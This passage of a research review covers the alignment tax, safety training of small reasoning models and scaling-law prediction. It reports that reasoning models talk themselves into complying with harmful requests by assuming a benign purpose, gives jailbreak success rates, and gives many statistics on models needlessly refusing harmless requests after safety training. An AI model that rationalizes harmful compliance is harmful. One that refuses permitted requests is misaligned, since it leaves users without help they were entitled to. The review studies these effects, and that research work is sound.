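The three ratios must average to a chosen $\alpha$. The method picks the ratios within that limit that make the blended model most likely to reproduce about 2,000 high-reward answers from the aligned model. At the same reward, it kept more ability than a single ratio did. Dividing the model into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the extra ratios fitted the reward too closely.

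To test the layer-wise method on larger models, the team applied it with an average ratio of 0.2 to two 7-billion-parameter models that other developers had aligned with DPO. Zephyr-7B-β is based on Mistral-7B, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma on Google's Gemma. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against its own to give the win rate.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
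| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Neither model's alignment score fell, and both recovered a little ability. The gains in win rate are too small to count as improvements, because on 805 prompts a win rate of 8 percent has a standard error of about 1 point. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 in general and report that it does not reduce alignment performance. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the remedies lowered the reward on OpenLLaMA-3B, and later work found a clearer drop in alignment performance.

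### Merging during training

Lu and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested one-off averaging on three models and then tried merging at every training step. Their method, OnDARE, takes the change that the optimizer proposes at a step, $\Delta\theta$, and adds a very small amount of $\tau$, the total change that SFT made to the base model:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

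$F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. The weight $\alpha$ has to be tiny because the addition happens at every step, and it was around 0.0000005 in tests on the smallest model. The addition steers training towards changes that also agree with SFT.

The table compares the SFT or instruction-tuned starting model, ordinary DPO, DPO followed by one-off averaging, and DPO with merging at every step. The benchmark average covers seven areas, including mathematics, coding and reading. AlpacaEval is a win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length.

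| Model and score | Start | DPO | DPO, then averaging | Merging at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 25.67 |

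One-off averaging removed all of the AlpacaEval gain in both Qwen models and hardly improved the benchmarks. Merging at every step kept all of the AlpacaEval gain and had the best benchmark average each time. LoRA and a stronger KL penalty, which are more familiar restraints, helped less. Compared with ordinary DPO, LoRA changed the benchmark average by between −0.1 and +0.6 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.16 to 0.33 points. A stronger KL penalty raised Llama's benchmark average by 1.0 point but lowered its AlpacaEval score by 1.02.

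Ordinary DPO had not lowered the benchmark average of any of these models, so there was no average loss for merging to reduce. It did lower scores in particular areas. In the smallest model, the score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5, and merging at every step lowered it by another 1.7 points. About two-thirds of the 1.3-point benchmark gain from merging on Llama came from one area, a test of unwanted switching between languages. With IPO, a variant of DPO, merging lowered Qwen1.5-7B's benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0. Merging also needs extra memory to store the SFT changes.

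### Choosing the preference data

Some comparisons reduce ability more than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted Anthropic's comparisons by three features and trained Llama-3.1-8B on a fifth of them at a time. They measured ability as the average score on five tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They measured alignment as the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

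The most informative feature of an answer pair was the gap between the log-probabilities per token that the starting model gave its two answers. Training on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps reduced ability by 0.08 points and improved alignment by 3.33, while training on the fifth with the largest gaps reduced ability by 3.48 points and improved alignment by only 1.75. If the model already gives the right answer a higher probability, further training on the pair adds little except drift, and if it gives the wrong answer a much higher probability, reversing that takes a large change.

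Differences in length within a pair also reduced ability. Ability fell by 0.38 points with pairs of similar length and by 2.19 with those that differed most, for about the same alignment gain. The third feature, how many words a pair shares with general test material, mainly affected alignment, which rose by 3.80 points with the pairs that overlapped least and by 1.67 with those that overlapped most.

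Kim and colleagues combined the three into a risk score and kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest risk. The table shows the changes in points for Llama-3.1-8B when the comparisons were about harmlessness.

| Training data | Ability | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.42 | +8.67 |
| Random 5 percent | −1.08 | +7.00 |
| Selected 5 percent | −0.93 | +10.82 |

Most of the protection against ability loss came from using less data. Training on a random 5 percent of the data avoided four-fifths of the loss, and careful selection mainly raised the alignment score. On helpfulness, training on the selected pairs lowered the same model's ability by 0.86 points and raised its alignment score by 4.61. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.38 points of ability and gained 3.39 in alignment on helpfulness, and lost 0.13 and gained 8.37 on harmlessness.

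These gains call for some caution because the alignment score measures only which of two given answers is more probable. A model could improve on it while both answers become less likely, as in likelihood displacement. The researchers also tuned the method on held-out questions from the same five tests of ability, so it may protect other abilities less well.

The advice from Kim and colleagues only partly agrees with that from Razin and colleagues. Both methods would tend to drop pairs with high CHES scores, which often have a longer rejected answer. But pairs with low CHES scores often have a longer preferred answer, which counts as a risk in Kim and colleagues' newer method. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same data, measuring both refusals and general ability.

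### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same score on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its other abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

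Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it rewards answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time and by method B 1 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning can remove the failures and keep the two methods in the same proportion, which results in a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats from the original model. SFT on a teacher's solutions that all use method B results in a divergence of about 4.6 nats for the same accuracy.

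*Retaining by Doing*, by Chen, Razin and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They traced reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current answers, and found that the KL penalty was not the main reason. SFT could gain much of the same protection if the model periodically wrote new training answers. In a toy task in *RL's Razor*, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when it trained on the correct labels closest to the starting model, which the researchers could calculate for that task.

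The models in both studies lost no performance on the new task, but neither study trained them to be helpful and harmless against a learned reward model. In that kind of training, using the model's own answers has not been enough to prevent losses. Lin and colleagues used rejection sampling, which trains only on such answers, and OpenLLaMA-3B still lost reading and translation ability as its reward rose. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, training Llama-3-8B on pairs of its own answers cut its refusals by more than half. Models trained with reinforcement learning can also drift far from their starting point. In two runs, 1-billion-parameter Pythia models ended up writing sentences without spaces.

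## Does safety training weaken small reasoning models?

Safety training can weaken a small reasoning model. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's ability in mathematics, depending heavily on the safety examples and the training method. Smaller models lost more than larger ones in the Qwen3 family, but size had no consistent effect in other families. Most methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

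### How reasoning training weakens refusals

Developers often make a reasoning model by taking a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and training it further on mathematics or code. This training can undo many of the refusals, even though it contains nothing harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared chat models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models made from them. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, the chat models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60 to 95 percent of the time. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a reasoning model's outputs, also weakened safety, whether or not the fine-tuned models wrote out their reasoning.

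The reasoning models could still recognize harm, labelling 95 to 99 percent of the same requests unsafe when asked. Their written reasoning often noted that a request was harmful and then assumed an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned. This remaining ability to recognize harm may be why refusals are easy to restore. Yong and Bach mixed just 50 safety examples into the reasoning training of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

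### The safety tax at 32 billion parameters

Adding safety training after reasoning training can weaken reasoning much more. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three reasoning models made from the same Qwen chat model and trained each one for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They compared direct refusals, where every answer has the same short thought followed by a refusal, with safety reasoning from the SafeChain dataset, where answers include a long written analysis.

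The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, both in percent.

| Training | s1.1: GPQA | s1.1: harmful | DeepSeek: GPQA | DeepSeek: harmful | LIMO: GPQA | LIMO: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning training | 58.6 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 29.5 |
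| Reasoning, then direct refusals | 35.4 | 0.8 | 40.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning, then SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 | 54.6 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 30.5 |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points for the DeepSeek and LIMO models and about 23 for s1.1. The average score of s1.1 on GPQA, MATH and the AIME fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the original chat model's 40.8 percent. SafeChain lowered GPQA scores less, by 1 to 8 points, but it also restored much less safety, and none in LIMO.

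All three models have 32 billion parameters, so these results alone don't show what happens in small models. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests.

### Why the style of the safety data matters

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the direct-refusal training on s1.1 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. As a possible remedy, they also had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text.

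The table gives average accuracy on the three tests used for both model sizes (GPQA, MATH and GSM8K) and the rate of harmful answers, in percent.

| Training | 7B: accuracy | 7B: harmful | 32B: accuracy | 32B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.4 | 55.1 | 82.3 | 59.5 |
| Direct refusals | 20.9 | 1.2 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Direct refusals, rewritten | 58.2 | 1.9 | 73.4 | 2.7 |

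The 7B model lost 47 points and the 32B model lost 26 with the original refusals, but each lost only about 9 with the rewritten ones. The smaller model was therefore more fragile only when the training data suited it poorly. The exact gap is uncertain because results vary between studies. After direct-refusal training, s1.1-32B scored 74.4 percent on MATH in this study but 48.8 in *Safety Tax*, although the two studies' scores before training were within a point of each other.

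Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example, so text to which the model assigns low probability requires larger changes. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to measure how improbable safety examples were under Qwen3-1.7B. Examples from a stronger teacher had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for examples the model had written itself, a difference of about 1.6 nats per token. To get safe examples from a model that often complies with harmful requests, they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the answers that a separate safety model approved, then trained the original model on them without the added instruction.

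They also tested whether the teacher's size causes the problem. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points when it trained on safety data written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of almost the same size, so a large loss doesn't require a larger teacher. However, the DeepSeek model was also the weaker reasoner, so part of the loss may come from the quality of its answers rather than their style.

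Xie and colleagues' evidence is similarly ambiguous. Rewriting replaces a thousand copies of one short thought with varied text, so variety may help as well as familiarity. Rewriting direct refusals raised the 7B model's average on four tests from 18.5 to 48.7 percent, but rewriting STAR-1, a dataset whose answers reason from written safety policies, raised it only from 40.7 to 44.1 percent. The average before safety training was 57.8 percent. They also report that accuracy fell as the model's mathematics answers became less similar to its earlier ones, but a model that stops solving problems will write different answers whatever the cause.

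The unrewritten data also caused many needless refusals. Before safety training, the 7B model answered all the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark. It refused about half of them after training on direct refusals or STAR-1, and 19 percent after training on R1-ACT, a dataset that teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful. Training on just ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the share of safe answers from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent, but the resulting models refused 48 to 70 percent of the harmless requests.

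### Comparisons across sizes

The best controlled comparison of small model sizes is in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, by Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026). They trained all the parameters of five reasoning models with three methods, using the same pool of prompts. The first method fine-tunes the model on SafeChain answers written by a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and the second, from Lee and colleagues, fine-tunes it on its own safe answers.

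In the third method, OPSA, the model in training answers a request while a frozen copy of it reads the same request with an added instruction to refuse if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The two differ most in about the first ten tokens, where an answer turns towards compliance or refusal, so the rest of the model's behaviour should change less.

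The table shows average percentages for the Qwen3 models. The rate of harmful answers is averaged over three sets of requests, the rate of needless refusals over two, and the reasoning score over five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 65.9 | 1.7 | 51.7 |
| 0.6B | Teacher's answers | 46.7 | 2.5 | 39.1 |
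| 0.6B | Own answers | 19.0 | 14.8 | 44.3 |
| 0.6B | OPSA | 15.4 | 6.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.7B | None | 49.2 | 0.2 | 71.4 |
| 1.7B | Teacher's answers | 40.5 | 1.3 | 66.3 |
| 1.7B | Own answers | 13.8 | 4.6 | 67.8 |
| 1.7B | OPSA | 3.9 | 11.9 | 72.0 |
| 8B | None | 27.3 | 0.8 | 84.0 |
| 8B | Teacher's answers | 34.0 | 0.8 | 84.3 |
| 8B | Own answers | 1.1 | 8.1 | 83.3 |
| 8B | OPSA | 1.9 | 6.2 | 86.6 |

With every safety training method, larger Qwen3 models lose less reasoning performance. Training on teacher-written answers lowered the 0.6B model's score by 12.7 points but did not lower the 8B model's. With OPSA, gains in coding offset some of the losses in the average scores. On MATH alone, OPSA lowered scores by 11.6 points at 0.6B, 3.9 at 1.7B and 0.6 at 8B.

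Size may not be the only reason, since the smaller models gave many more harmful answers to begin with and training had more to change. The trend also doesn't hold in DeepSeek's distilled models. With teacher-written answers, the 1.5B model lost 1.4 points and the 8B model lost 3.5. Training on the models' own answers lowered their scores by 3.6 and 1.9 points respectively, and OPSA lowered them by 0.3 and 1.2. But DeepSeek built the smaller model from Qwen and the larger from Llama, so this comparison doesn't isolate size. *aiXamine* (2026) also found that distilled models made from the same base could differ greatly in safety, often by more than models from unrelated families.

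The effect of safety training also depends on how much of the model it can change. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, while Fu and colleagues updated every parameter. When Qwen3-0.6B trained on its own safe answers with LoRA, its MATH score fell by 1 point and it still gave harmful answers to 37 percent of requests. When Fu and colleagues updated every parameter, the score fell by 13 points and the harmful rate was 19 percent. Even training on direct refusals with LoRA lowered average reasoning scores by only 4.3 points for the 0.6B model and 0.9 for the 1.7B model, and the 8B model gained 1.9. But the three models refused 84, 62 and 38 percent of the harmless XSTest requests, respectively.

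Safety training with LoRA can still reduce accuracy. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), LoRA training on SafeChain lowered the accuracy of reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by about 20 percent, even when the training data included reasoning examples.

### Safety reasoning on a small budget

Writing out its reasoning about safety helps a model resist disguised harmful requests, but it makes every answer longer, which is a problem on a phone. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained small models to reason about safety only when a request looks like a jailbreak. The training started from ordinary chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show how it affects long mathematical reasoning.

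EASE has two phases. In the first, the small model learns from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that uses written policies to analyse harmful requests. This teacher worked better than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, a result that fits the earlier finding that small students learn poorly from very strong reasoners. In the second, the researchers find jailbreaks that defeat the original chat model and train the small model to reason about 1,500 of them. They also train it to respond directly to 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones.

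The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jailbreak success is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and answer length on HellaSwag.

| Training | Jailbreak success | GSM8K | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 63.8% | 29 |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 63.0% | 30 |
| Safety reasoning on every request | 11.7% | 62.7% | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9% | 64.3% | 31 |

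EASE cut jailbreak success from 46.7 to 5.4 percent in Qwen2.5 3B and from 32.5 to 3.4 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. Each model lost about 0.4 points on GSM8K, which is well within chance variation, and at most 1.1 points on MMLU. Direct refusals lowered the Llama model's GSM8K score by 4 points.

EASE may have an advantage on WildJailbreak because its second phase trains on jailbreaks from the same collection. On another set of real jailbreaks, the 1.5B model did slightly worse with EASE than with reasoning on every request (3.5 against 2.2 percent). Shi and colleagues showed that EASE models don't use safety reasoning on ordinary test questions, but they did not report how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

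### Reinforcement learning with safety rewards

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to safety. After a short round of fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model writes several answers to each harmful request. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 1 on each of four points: whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the final answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. The reward is the sum of the four grades. A language model's judgment is less certain than a program's check of a number, although the paper calls these rewards verifiable. GPT-4o agreed with human graders 90 to 94 percent of the time.

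The training mixes in mathematics, coding and general problems, and adjusts the safety update when it conflicts with them. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ that of the reasoning loss. The method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If the two gradients agree, their dot product is positive and the method leaves the safety gradient unchanged. Suppose instead that $g_s = (3, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 2)$. Their dot product is −2, so the formula removes $(0, -1)$ and leaves $(3, 0)$, which no longer conflicts with $g_r$. This protects reasoning only for small steps and only on the problems used to compute $g_r$. To keep more of the safety update, the method computes $g_r$ from the problems that conflict least with that update, so the most vulnerable problems get less protection.

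The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on WildJailbreak and the average percentage score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. It also includes results for fine-tuning on STAR-1 and for GRPO with a single safety reward.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: SAVeR² | Ability: before | Ability: STAR-1 | Ability: plain GRPO | Ability: SAVeR² |
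|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.0 | 2.0 | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 46.8 | 1.6 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 44.0 | 0.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² kept average ability within 1.5 points of its starting level at every size. With STAR-1, the loss grew from 2.5 points at 1.5B to 4.7 at 14B, the opposite of the Qwen3 trend. Only a little of SAVeR²'s protection comes from the gradient adjustment. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 percent on MATH and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on a coding test. The model had scored 39.8 on that coding test before safety training, so even with the adjustment it lost 6.1 points there, much more than its average loss.

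Reinforcement learning is also slow. In Lee and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO with a safety reward took 21 hours, while fine-tuning on the model's own answers took 3. GRPO preserved reasoning slightly better (45.7 versus 44.0 percent) but had a worse average score across harmful answers and needless refusals.

The 7B scores for SAVeR² also came with many needless refusals. They match the scores of a version that refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests across three tests, up from 4.7 percent before training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training and rewarded helpful answers to them, the refusal rate fell to 22.3 percent, but harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 1.6 to 4.4 percent.

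## Can small models predict the abilities of larger ones?

Researchers can use small models to predict a larger model's loss fairly well if they tune the small models carefully and don't extrapolate too far. Benchmark scores are harder to predict because they often change irregularly as loss falls. Even so, small models can usually show which of two training datasets is better. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, and much of it covers only models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

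### Why choices are easier to predict than scores

A developer may want to predict a larger model's loss, its benchmark score, or which of two training choices will work better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures for scores and choices. Prediction error is the gap between the predicted and actual scores. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of training choices for which the method correctly predicts which will work better.

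Suppose a team predicts that a large model will score 50 percent if trained on dataset A and 46 percent if trained on dataset B, and the real scores are 62 and 57. Both predictions are more than 10 points too low, but the team still chooses the better dataset because the two errors are nearly equal. If the team instead predicts 51.0 and 50.5 and the real scores are 50.5 and 51.0, each prediction is only half a point off, but the team chooses the worse dataset.

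The errors don't cancel if one dataset is better for small models and the other for large ones. Ranking datasets at a single small size cannot detect this crossover.

### Tuning very small models

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tested how small the models used to fit a scaling law can be. They fitted the usual formula for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its prediction at 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

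With 4 combinations per size, the team found no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, the team found a law, but it extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

Very small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of including at least one such combination at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73 percent.

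Fewer hyperparameters also matter in larger models. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, which drops to one in their larger models. After $M$ random tries, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Halving that distance takes four times as many tries if $\gamma$ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if $\gamma$ is 1.

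In studies that try the same few settings at every size, the smallest models will usually end up furthest from their best loss, so size will seem to help more than it does. A scaling law fitted to those results may predict too low a loss for a large model. Comparisons between two training methods can also go wrong, because the default settings may happen to suit one of them better.

Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98 percent, but a scaling law was already visible without it. The method of counting parameters, including whether to count the embedding table, made little difference.

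Models of these sizes take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, and one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. So 256 runs at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters together use about a third as much compute as a single 1-billion-parameter run.

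### Limits of extrapolation

The 268-million-parameter test model is eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. This is a larger extrapolation than the reinforcement learning prediction from 32 to 72 billion parameters, but the test model is still smaller than most models people use.

To test how well the law extrapolates, Lourie and colleagues fitted it several times to separate samples of 128 runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of $E$, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, varied widely. For a very large model, the other two terms of the formula are close to zero, so comparing two methods at that scale amounts to comparing two unreliable estimates of $E$.

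This problem arose in their own case study, which compared putting a transformer's normalization layers before each block of computation (pre-norm) with putting them after it (post-norm). These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

Pre-norm did better than post-norm at the sizes tested, from 4 to 134 million parameters. The fitted laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each method had its own value of $E$, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The team sensibly chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data, but they could not have decided from the extrapolated curves alone.

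A scaling law also describes only one way of training, so a law fitted to small models trained the old way cannot predict how much a new method will lower loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. These figures don't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

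### From loss to benchmark scores

Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss leaves its benchmark score uncertain. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tests from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tests, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

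The text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. When researchers measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. Ten of the tests also appeared in DataDecide, and three showed clearly different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the older study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too close together. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of models and tests, and better experiments might raise it.

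Later papers report more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter stays fixed. The results for Ai2's Olmicro models are also encouraging, since their average score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but averaging over many tests hides irregularities in individual ones.

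*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores and token-level losses of many open models. The network learns to predict a model's later scores without assuming that they follow a particular curve. Its predictions on 66 tests were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts larger models' scores on tests where small models score zero. The researchers give the small models hints of varying strength, which raises their scores enough to reveal differences between them. They fit one law relating score to model scale and hint strength, then set hint strength to zero to predict a larger model's score without hints. A law fitted to the same small models' scores without hints predicted too high a score.

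### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is a much better guide to ability among models trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each checkpoint they measured loss on general text, $L_{\text{text}}$, and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, $L_{\text{test}}$. The two followed

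$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that training on a given dataset can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

Changing the training data moved models onto a different curve. Model size, optimizer settings and context length had little or no effect, and the tokenizer usually had only a small one. Even Mamba, an architecture very different from the transformer, stayed close to the same curve. Two models with the same training data and the same loss should therefore have similar abilities, even if they differ in size.

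This is compatible with irregular benchmark scores because the study measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. The Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, but their loss on the correct answers still fell along the curve. An answer can become steadily more probable for a long time before it becomes the most probable option.

Lourie and colleagues found a similar match for accuracy when they compared pre-norm and post-norm, though only on tests easy enough for very small models, such as ARC-Easy. Their method relies on this match. If two architectures have the same training data, the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the matching abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They warn that this reasoning fails in research on training data, where the relation between loss and ability changes.

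Post-training also changes a model's abilities in ways that pretraining loss does not capture. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) proposed loss as a common measure of progress across AI companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but noted that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap for open reasoning models. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent).

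### Choosing training data

Since loss is a poor guide when the data change, Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets directly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

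Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for training a larger model about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. The small models use only about 2 percent of the larger model's training compute. None of eight methods that extrapolated a scaling law for each dataset did better for the same compute. Such methods can in principle predict when the dataset that is better at small scale will be worse at large scale, but fitting each curve adds error.

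The choice is more likely to be right when the gap between the datasets' scores is large compared with the random variation between runs. If each measured score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the better dataset scores higher about 76 percent of the time when the true gap is 1 point, and about 98 percent of the time when it is 3 points. Even among the 1-billion-parameter models, repeated runs on one dataset could have a standard deviation of 2 points on a test, so some of the wrong choices were probably between datasets that were nearly tied.

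Very small models can be better predictors when researchers measure the probability they give the correct answer instead of their accuracy. On two coding tests, the models solved so few problems that accuracy was almost useless for choosing data. Using probability, researchers could correctly predict about 80 percent of the time which dataset would give the larger model higher accuracy. The same change didn't help on two mathematics tests, where predictions of accuracy stayed close to guessing.

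In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (ICLR 2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry asked whether changing the training data affects small and large models alike. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the small ones used 175 times less compute. On HellaSwag and COPA, another test of common sense, the correlation was strong even when the small models' accuracy was no better than chance.

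The agreement between small and large models was weaker for the 40-million-parameter models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. At the level of individual questions, small and large models responded alike to a change of data on most HellaSwag questions, but less often on SQuAD questions.

Khaddaj and colleagues then used small models to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text always beat randomly selected text, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Choosing individual documents therefore seems to need a closer match in size than comparing whole datasets. Their ten datasets also included single sources such as Wikipedia, which are probably easier to tell apart from other datasets than two versions of a web collection are from each other.

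### Learning rates and data rankings

Tuning can also change which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version of it with more of the repeated text removed. The original produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did at a slightly higher rate.

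They explain the reversal with an approximation for one training step, in which the change in held-out loss is

$$\Delta \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

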